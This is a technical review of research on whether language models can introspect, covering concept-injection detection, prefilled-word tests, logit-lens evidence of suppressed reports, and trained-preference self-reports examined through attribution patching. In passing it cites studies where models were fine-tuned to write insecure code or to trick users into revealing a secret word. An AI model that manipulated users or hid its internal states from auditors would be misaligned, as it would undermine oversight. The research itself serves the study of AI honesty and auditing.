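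In most failures, the model answered that it had detected nothing. Sometimes the concept still appeared in the answer, as when a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

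The model did much better when the prompt explained injection. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers hinted at the right concept.

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The model then had to repeat the sentence exactly in one run and say what word it was thinking about in another. All the models did both much more often than chance, so the injection had not simply overwritten the sentence. Lindsey also told models to think about a particular concept, such as aquariums, while copying out a sentence. Their activations resembled the concept's vector more closely than when they were told not to think about it. This is evidence that the models can control an internal state, though Lindsey notes that such control may not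 require introspection.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's prefilled-word experiment tests a different kind of self-report. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind, then fills in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say it. Models usually say it was an accident. They can give this answer without introspection, since anyone can see that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence.

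Lindsey then injected the bread vector into the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the filled-in reply. This made Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented reasons why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread *after* the reply, did not have the same effect. Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against its earlier activations, which include something like a plan for what to say.

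The text is identical in every condition, so the change in the answer must come from the activations. But the injection might also have made the model interpret the sentence as being about bread, and the model could then have worked out afresh that "bread" was a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence out. This shows that it could read the words, but the injection might still have changed how it interpreted them. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between recomputing what one would have said and consulting a stored intention.

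The experimenter supplied the word in every trial, so "I meant to say that" is false as an account of where the word came from. It is accurate only if the injected pattern counts as an intention. The experiment is therefore better evidence for grounding than for accuracy.

The effect was strongest just past the middle layer and absent at the layer that worked best for noticing injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that different self-reports rely on different mechanisms, so success on one injection task is weak evidence of success on another.

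### An observer with the text and an observer with the activations

If half the trials contain an injection, a model that detects 20% of the injections and raises no false alarms is right 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the text can't do better than 50%, because the text is the same on both kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues agree that the test meets the privileged-access condition by design.

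Injection also avoids the problem that near-identical models caused for self-prediction, because a fresh copy of the model given the same prompt without the injection has no information about the change to the original.

An experimenter who can read the activations could detect the injection by running the same prompt through an untouched copy of the model and comparing the two sets of activations at the injected layer. Any difference beyond rounding error would reveal the injection. This check takes about as much computation as the model's own reading of the prompt, and it would be right practically every time. Subtracting one set from the other would also recover the injected vector, which the experimenter could then compare with a list of known vectors to identify the concept.

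So the Claude models meet the thicker definition if the third party is a user or an outside auditor who can't see the model's internals, but not if it is a developer.

### Does the injection just make the model say yes?

To check whether injections simply make a model agree with everything, the experimenter has to inject the same vectors and ask about something else. A lack of false positives can't rule this out, because such a model would say yes on injection trials and no on control trials, exactly as a successful introspector would.

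Lindsey did this with questions to which the model normally says no, and found that it did not say yes more often. But such questions can be so easy that the model still says no even when steering pushes it towards yes. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe an experiment by Godet on Mistral-22B. Steering shifted the scores towards "yes" by a similar amount for the introspection question and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

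Suppose "yes" starts 4 points below "no" on the introspection question and 10 points below on the arithmetic question, and the injection raises it by 3 points on both. By the softmax formula, the probability of "yes" goes from 2% to 27% on the first question and from 0.005% to 0.09% on the second. An experimenter counting answers would see a large effect on the introspection question and none on the arithmetic question, although the injection raised "yes" by the same number of points on both.

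*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) included control questions unrelated to introspection. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under some prompts the probability changed more on the confusing questions.

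Lederman and Mahowald measured the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which avoids the problem. In Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, they measured it at intermediate layers. Injection raised the ratio on the introspection question but lowered it on plain questions whose answer is no. This is good evidence that injection doesn't push these two models towards "yes" in general.

An injected model may still have a narrower bias toward agreeing with anything that resembles the injection prompt. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where the first-person question had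 a clear advantage, Qwen said yes to it more often than to these other questions. At the remaining layers, this bias may explain most of the apparent detections.

The model might also claim a detection because the injected concept makes it more likely to talk about bread. Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that penalised any mention of a concept, and their models still made some correct detections without false positives.

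### Asking where instead of whether

A test without yes-or-no answers removes much of this problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues gave models a prompt with ten labelled words. They injected a vector at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on its own output and no other model had to grade the answer.

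| Model | Correct position, when there was an injection | Correct "none", when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. A bias towards claiming an injection might explain why a model doesn't answer "none", but it can't help the model choose the correct position. Random vectors of the same size produced less than 10% accuracy, so the size of the disturbance was not enough by itself for the model to locate the injection.

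The results behind these averages vary a good deal. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the digits used as labels, Llama wrongly claimed an injection on 26 of 30 control trials. They also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials, so the results describe favourable concepts. The final test used ten new candidate words, but the injected concepts all came from this set.

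### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

A model could pass all these tests by detecting that something is odd, even if it can't tell whether the oddness is in its activations or its input. With only injected and normal trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they changed nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to keep mentioning it.

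When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma-3-27B called 48.5% of these trials injections, compared with 10.9% of the real injections. Singh and colleagues then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers to a conversational version of the question:

| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
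| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a vector | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed the concept through the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama reported that something had happened on most injection trials, but its answers then split almost evenly between the two explanations. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. The table gives some sign that Llama could tell the two cases apart, since it answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for manipulated prompts. But results varied widely between concepts, and with a differently worded question Llama was near chance and favoured "injection".

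The comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. The manipulated prompt contains sentences such as "You are obsessed with apples", which any competent reader can spot. A model that misses them may have misunderstood the task, and its answers are then weak evidence about what it can detect internally. It is also unclear which of the two possible answers is wrong, because telling a model to think constantly about apples in a sense puts a thought into it.

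The injections may also have been unusually hard to tell apart from text. Singh and colleagues injected at the layer where each model detected injections best. In the main version of the test, this was layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through the network. At such an early layer, the activations still largely reflect the input words, so changing them may be much like changing the words. Repeating the three-way test with injections at later layers would show whether this matters.

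Other experiments suggest that not every oddity leads a model to claim it has detected an injection. Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's reply to the instructions from "Ok" to a random concept word such as "Bread", an oddity visible in the text. Without an injection, Qwen and Llama still never claimed to detect one. Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the name of a concept instead of injecting the concept, and the models rarely identified its position. Both oddities are milder than a paragraph about being obsessed with apples, so a general detector with a high threshold could still explain all the results.

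Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection, not as a rival to it, if the model's report depends on that change by an internal route and does more than put the injected pattern into words. The disagreement is partly about what the model reports. "Something is unusual" is accurate on both injection trials and manipulated-prompt trials, but these models can't reliably tell enough to justify reporting "You injected a thought."

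### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections but named the right concept in only 1% to 14% of trials. Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

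These rates exclude incoherent answers, which were common at some layers. For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald also kept only the strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more, so the Llama results show that detection is possible in that model but not how typical it is.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models could partly detect the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Instead, they tended to name common, pleasant, concrete things regardless of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who noticed their own reactions but made up the causes.

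The models probably name the right concept, when they do, because the injection pushes them to talk about it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after as many as 43 words on average, perhaps because the steering needed time to overcome the default guess. Changing "Ok" to the injected concept word also raised correct naming by up to 18 points but detection by at most 11.

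Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about which concept was injected. They added a vector for one of nine concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking anything. The model could still use the altered activations when it processed the question, because a model stores some of its earlier computation to avoid repeating it. They then gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the concepts and measured the probability of each digit in layers near the top of the network. In the best of 24 prompting conditions, these probabilities identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, they carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log<sub>2</sub> 9 = 3.17.

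Because the digits were shuffled, the result can't be explained by the injection simply making the model more likely to say the injected word. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the result may show only that traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as traces of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found that the model detected injections no better than chance in the condition where the concept was easiest to recover.

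Test designers should therefore score detection and naming separately. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett regard detection as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. The vector is very directly connected with the word "bread", so a correct name is much weaker evidence against bypassing.

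### Detections that the final answer hides

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first gave Qwen a prompt that accurately described the injection. The probability that Qwen would say yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a short document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

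Macar and colleagues got a similar increase by changing the model. Chat models learn to refuse certain requests, and a single direction in their activations largely controls this refusal. Removing that direction from Gemma-3-27B raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

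A higher detection rate can mean that the model has become better at telling the two kinds of trial apart, or just more willing to say yes. Psychologists separate the two with the measure

*d′* = *z*(yes rate with injection) − *z*(yes rate without injection)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that becomes more willing to say yes on all trials keeps roughly the same *d′*.

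| | Yes without injection | Yes with injection | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 |
| Gemma, unmodified | 0% | 10.8% | Unknown |
| Gemma, refusal direction removed | 7.3% | 63.8% | 1.8 |

The document seems to have made Qwen's answers much more sensitive to the injection. Gemma may only have become more willing to report an injection. An observed false-positive rate of 0% doesn't give an exact *d′*, but if the true rate was about 0.1%, the unmodified model's *d′* was already about 1.8. That possibility fits Macar and colleagues' view that the model already had the capacity, but its training against claiming inner states had kept the capacity from showing in its answers.

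The logit lens gives more direct signs of suppression. This technique applies the network's final scoring step to activations from an earlier layer, to show what the model would output if it stopped there. In Qwen, the probability of "yes" on injection trials came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their larger models. On trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials.

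The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. Asking Qwen whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 84% accuracy when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text, which was higher than with the accurate description and the document. Falsely telling Qwen that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

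Failing one version of the test is weak evidence that a model can't detect injections. Qwen2.5-72B detected no injections in Singh and colleagues' version, but in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' version it was 55% accurate without a document and between 79% and 94% accurate with each of the documents they tried. Experimenters can also easily try many prompts and report only the best, so they should choose a prompt using one set of concepts and test it on another.

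Training can raise the rates much further. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train one extra vector, which they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false positives. They also describe work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. Singh and colleagues exclude such results because training may install a new mechanism for the task. Macar and colleagues' vector is less open to this objection because it didn't change the model's weights and the same parts of the network remained important for detection, but it does little to show what the model could do without the vector.

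### What happens inside the network

To find the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues first tested whether detected concepts simply push the model along one direction that leads to "yes". If so, reversing the sign of a vector that triggers a detection should push the model towards "no" and stop the detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors with each sign. Both signs triggered a detection in 23% of these pairs, compared with 3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually missed. This counts against a single "yes" direction, but not against a detector that responds to any large enough disturbance.

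Macar and colleagues then traced a two-stage process. A set of features in the later layers, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No" by default. A very large number of features in earlier layers respond to different kinds of injection and together suppress the gates, though no small group of them had much effect alone. Returning the top 200 gates to their uninjected values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one made the model claim a detection up to 25% of the time.

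The mechanism appears to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Before that stage, the model reported injections less often on trials with an injection than on trials without one, so the improvement can't be explained only by the model answering yes less often. Nobody knows why this training helps. As Lindsey notes, models never encounter injected concepts in training, so the mechanism presumably developed for some other purpose.

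Zou and colleagues found a comparable division in their task among attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. To show this, they took a run without an injection and replaced the outputs of both groups. The middle-layer heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at a different word. The model named the word from the later heads' run on about 39% of trials and the word from the middle-layer heads' run on about 4%.

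The size of an injection did not fully determine whether a model noticed it. Concepts that the models located well and those they located poorly disturbed the first group of heads by fairly similar amounts, but the heads were better able to detect the well-located ones. Zou and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on which representations a model can put into words. If a model misses a concept because it cannot put it into words, the failure may reflect a limit on what the model can report more than a fault in the test.

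These mechanisms are more elaborate than the rule that prints a warning when the activations get too large. They show that the reports depend on the injection through an internal route, as grounding and internality require. They don't show whether the second-order condition is met, because a chain of features that ends by switching off "No" might react to a disturbance without representing it as a disturbance.

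### The verdict under each definition

The lightweight definition applies most clearly when the model reports that something unusual has happened. The experimenter chose at random which trials had an injection, the model's reports track those trials, and interventions on the network show part of the causal path. The model's naming of the concept is weaker evidence, at least in the open models, because the injection could produce the word even if the model recognised nothing. The definition doesn't apply to a signal that appears in the middle layers but never reaches the answer, because such a signal is not a self-report.

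A model can meet the definition on some trials and still give unreliable reports. If half the trials contain injections, the detection rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is at the 3% limit, a "yes" is correct 87% of the time and a "no" only about 55% of the time. If just one conversation in 100 contained an injection, a "yes" would be correct only 6% of the time at the same rates. An auditor who wanted to use such reports would need thousands of control trials to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

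Under the thicker definition, correct detections show that the model has privileged access relative to anyone who sees only the text. But it has this advantage because the state was injected artificially. A model's ordinary states follow from its text and weights, so a model that notices an injected "bread" concept may have no such advantage when it reports its uncertainty or its reasons for an answer.

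## Testing whether a report comes from the preference it describes

An injected concept disappears when the experimenter stops adding it, but training can give a model a lasting state, such as a preference, and the experimenter still knows what that state should be. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used training this way to test whether models can report how they make decisions, not just what they will decide.

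### Random preferences for fictional characters

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, which differed on five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. A weight of 80 on ceiling height means that Macbeth strongly prefers high ceilings, and −80 means that he strongly prefers low ones. The character picks the option with the higher score

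*U*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>*

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the option's value on attribute *i*, rescaled so that square feet and miles are comparable.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples included the options and the choice, but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights each model was using in these new choices. The estimated weights correlated 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

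The researchers collected self-reports in new conversations. They showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. The conversations therefore contained none of the model's own choices for it to read back.

Random weights prevent the model from answering by common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so a model could guess an ordinary buyer's preference, but Macbeth is just as likely to want low ones. This protection is slightly incomplete, because a model that learned the weights imperfectly may have kept some of its ordinary preferences, which common sense could predict. The researchers checked for this by asking the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions.

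| Correlation of reports with the weights that guided the trained model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The highest correlation anyone has found in people on this kind of task is about 0.80.

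The extra training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, and the correlation between their reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the preference weights were no longer random. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean would like is probably close to anyone else's, and the training may have taught it to put such guesses into numbers.

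### Describing a tendency learned from examples

The method came from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of a general tendency and found that the models could then name it. In one experiment, the examples always favoured the riskier of two options without calling it risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models, changing only a small part of one layer. When asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", the model trained on risky choices described itself correctly every time. A model trained to write insecure code reported this in 85% of answers. Models trained to trick the user into saying a secret word revealed the word in 56% to 66% of answers, depending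 on the word.

A single steering vector reproduced nearly all of this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices does little more than add one constant vector to the activations. They used the logit lens to see which words the vector for safe choices promotes, and the top ten included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. A vector like that could make a model both pick the safe option and answer "safety" when asked what it prefers. The self-description would be correct even if the model had found out nothing about its own choices.

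### Two causal paths

Betley and colleagues recognised the problem. They wrote that a correct report might come from "a kind of introspection performed by the model at run-time" or from a common cause, with the same training data producing both the tendency and the report. A common cause would make this a case of Morris and Plunkett's causal bypassing. Suppose training gives the model a weight of 80 on ceiling height when it chooses for Macbeth, and it later reports "80". There are two ways this could happen:

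- **Through the preference:** training on Macbeth's choices → the weight the model uses when it chooses → the report "80"
- **Bypassing the preference:** training on Macbeth's choices → a separately stored fact that Macbeth loves high ceilings → the report "80"

On the second path, training still produces the weight that guides the choices, but the report doesn't depend on it. Correlations like those in the table don't distinguish the two paths. To do that, an experimenter would have to change the weight after training and leave any stored fact unchanged. If the model then chose low ceilings for Macbeth, a report that depended on the preference would change to about −80, while one that didn't would still be 80.

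Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model's reports come from the preferences they describe. They say the fine-tuning may have had the side effect of instilling a disposition to report the weights accurately.

A report that bypasses the preference it describes fails the lightweight definition's causal condition. The thicker definition has no such condition, so a report based on a stored fact could in principle pass if it were more reliable than any outsider's. But the experiment measured reliability only on preferences that had not changed since training. If Macbeth's preference changed, the stored fact would be wrong, while an outsider who watched a few new choices would notice the change, so the model's measured advantage could disappear.

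The steering vector is harder to classify because the answer depends on what we call the preference. If the vector is the preference, the report depends on the state it describes, since removing the vector removes both the gambling and the self-description. If the preference is the tendency to gamble, the vector is a common cause of the tendency and the report. An experimenter could try to separate the tendency from the report by leaving the vector in place and disabling whatever later part of the network compares the two gambles. If the model stopped favouring risk but still called itself risk-seeking, the report would not depend on the tendency.

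### Learning to choose before learning to report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for the causal path inside the network. They repeated the character task on Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Everything the model learns about the characters is therefore in the adapter.

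The 32-billion-parameter model was measured early and late in training. Its decision performance, which is the correlation between the intended weights and those inferred from its choices, rose from 0.82 to 0.92. The correlation between its reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83, although no training example contained a report.

The early version could act on its preferences but could hardly describe them, so a model can learn a preference without learning to report it accurately. This counts against the simplest kind of bypassing, in which each example teaches both the choice and the description, but it doesn't rule out a stored description that takes longer to form.

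Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices, which nobody has explained. In a single run, Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it reported, and its reports stayed fairly accurate even early in training. Perhaps it tried out some choices in its reasoning and inferred the weights from them. If so, its reports would fail Lindsey's internality requirement.

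To find where the preferences were stored, the researchers removed the adapter's contribution from successive layers. The late version was affected five or six layers earlier in the network than the early version. They then returned to the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately, and trained an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers produced reports that had no correlation, or a negative one, with its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the network already has machinery for putting such information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it is stored early enough.

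### Attribution patching

If the report comes from the preference, choosing and reporting should rely on some of the same parts of the network. Activation patching tests directly which parts matter by replacing one component's output with its value from another run and measuring how much the answer changes. This needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large network.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each component, it multiplies how far the output actually moves by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to very small changes in that output. Atkinson and colleagues calculated these products at seven points as they scaled the adapter up from zero to full strength, then averaged them. This gave each component one score for its contribution to choosing and another for its contribution to reporting.

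They compared the two lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, suppose there are three components, and their scores for reporting are 3, 2 and 0. The similarity is 0.94 if the scores for choosing are 4, 1 and 0, but only 0.13 if they are 0, 1 and 4.

The researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same examples, but one started from the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other from the late version. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well, but the model built from the early version reported badly and the one built from the late version reported accurately.

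| | Inaccurate reporters | Accurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between choosing and reporting | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Layer that matters most for choosing | 49 | 38 |
| Layer that matters most for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in similarity runs from 0.16 to 0.36. Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers also intervened directly, switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

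This is the best evidence so far that a model's report of a trained preference can come from that preference. If the reports relied on a completely separate stored fact, the parts of the model that matter for choosing should have mattered little for reporting. A more decisive test would be to edit the shared parts so that the model's preference reversed, then check whether the reported weight reversed too.

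### Limits of the comparison

All the accurate reporters were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version. The 32 pairs therefore compare only two models, one trained much longer than the other. Longer training might make choosing and reporting share more components whether or not it makes the reports accurate. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the early version, which reported some characters much better than others. Similarity was higher for the better-reported characters, but the correlation was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

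The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. A model that reports accurately but has a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer by a mechanism unrelated to its choices. If so, it would meet the accuracy condition of the lightweight definition but not the causal one.

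The preferences are also unusually simple, with five numbers and a weighted sum. The researchers repeated the layer-removal experiment on Gemma 4 and again found the preferences in earlier layers when reports were accurate, but in that model accurate reporting did not lag behind good choosing. The attribution results come only from Qwen3. Still, the method doesn't require anyone to understand a report's content, so if it works outside this setting, it would be very useful for reports that nobody can check.

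### Stored self-knowledge and current monitoring

Comșa and Shanahan's rule against reports that merely repeat facts learned in training is hard to apply to preferences, because the model learned and stored those too. Similarly, a person who says they like quiet hotels is probably remembering this about themselves rather than comparing two hotels and observing how they choose.

I would count a stored preference as a legitimate source if the model uses the same stored information to choose, because the report then depends on the state it describes, as the lightweight definition requires. I would not count a stored sentence about the preference that the model doesn't use when choosing. Reporting from either source is not monitoring in the stronger sense, which would require the model to notice how much ceiling height is influencing its current choice. Singh and colleagues point out that the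 character task does not test this stronger ability, since a model could report accurately by retrieving a fact about the preference.

The difference matters in new situations. Morris and Plunkett argue that training can't supply a stored description for each one, whereas a report that depends on the model's current state could stay accurate.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether reports still match a model's behaviour after that behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The correct answers in the training data described the model before training, but training changed its behaviour somewhat, so some of those descriptions no longer applied. On new questions where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure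 was 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

Like Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour, this is evidence against the explanation that the model relies on memorised facts about an earlier self. But the result depended on an extra part of the training that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without it, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many places in the network. The effects on behaviour and on explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the extra part and 0.527 in the one trained without it. The model might still produce its explanations by silently working out its answer with and without the hint, which would be self-simulation rather than monitoring of a decision in progress.

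An experimenter could test for current monitoring in the character task by changing a weight for one conversation only. Suppose steering makes ceiling height matter much less to the model's choices for Macbeth, and the experimenter confirms this from the choices. A report based on a stored description would still be 80, while one based on the current state would be lower. The experimenter should also ask about floor area, to check whether the steering lowers every number the model writes.

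Such interventions may also be useful in training. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports of an internal signal relied on other signals that usually accompany it. Training on interventions reduced this reliance.

### Which outside observer?

None of the character studies measured how much more accurate the models' reports were than an outside predictor's guesses, so whether the models meet the thicker definition depends on how well an untested observer would do. An observer who sees only the conversation containing the report has no information about random weights. The original GPT-4o is roughly such an observer, and its correlation of 0.10 is far below the trained model's 0.54.

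The result may be different if the observer can watch the model choose. As Singh and colleagues note, anyone can estimate the weights from the model's choices, which is how the researchers measured them. Atkinson and colleagues inferred each character's weights from 16 choices but averaged 24 reports, and a choice takes one token while a report takes dozens, so the observer's method needed less computation than the self-report. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the model gave ten reports per character and the researchers used 50 choices. An observer limited to the same computation as the self-report would have had less evidence there and might have been less accurate than the self-report.

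For a fair comparison, the experimenter should use the reported weights and the observer's weights to predict a new set of choices, and see which predicts better. Scoring the observer against weights calculated by the observer's own method would be unfair.

Another model trained on the same choices would also be a demanding observer, because the model being tested may only have learned facts about Macbeth. It could report those facts as it might report that Hamlet is indecisive, without drawing on anything specific to itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from identical examples, so each model's reports might fit the other's choices almost as well as its own.

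Because the models learned the intended weights imperfectly, researchers can check where the reports come from. GPT-4o's own weights correlate 0.84 with the intended ones, and its reports correlate 0.54 with its own weights. If the reports reflect only what the model learned about Macbeth from the examples, they should correlate more strongly with the intended weights, at about 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64. If they reflect only the model's own weights, including its mistakes, their correlation with the intended weights should be about 0.54 × 0.84 = 0.45. These figures assume exact measurements of the model's own weights. Errors in estimating those weights from 50 choices would raise the second figure and make the two explanations harder to tell apart, so the experimenter should collect many more choices per character.
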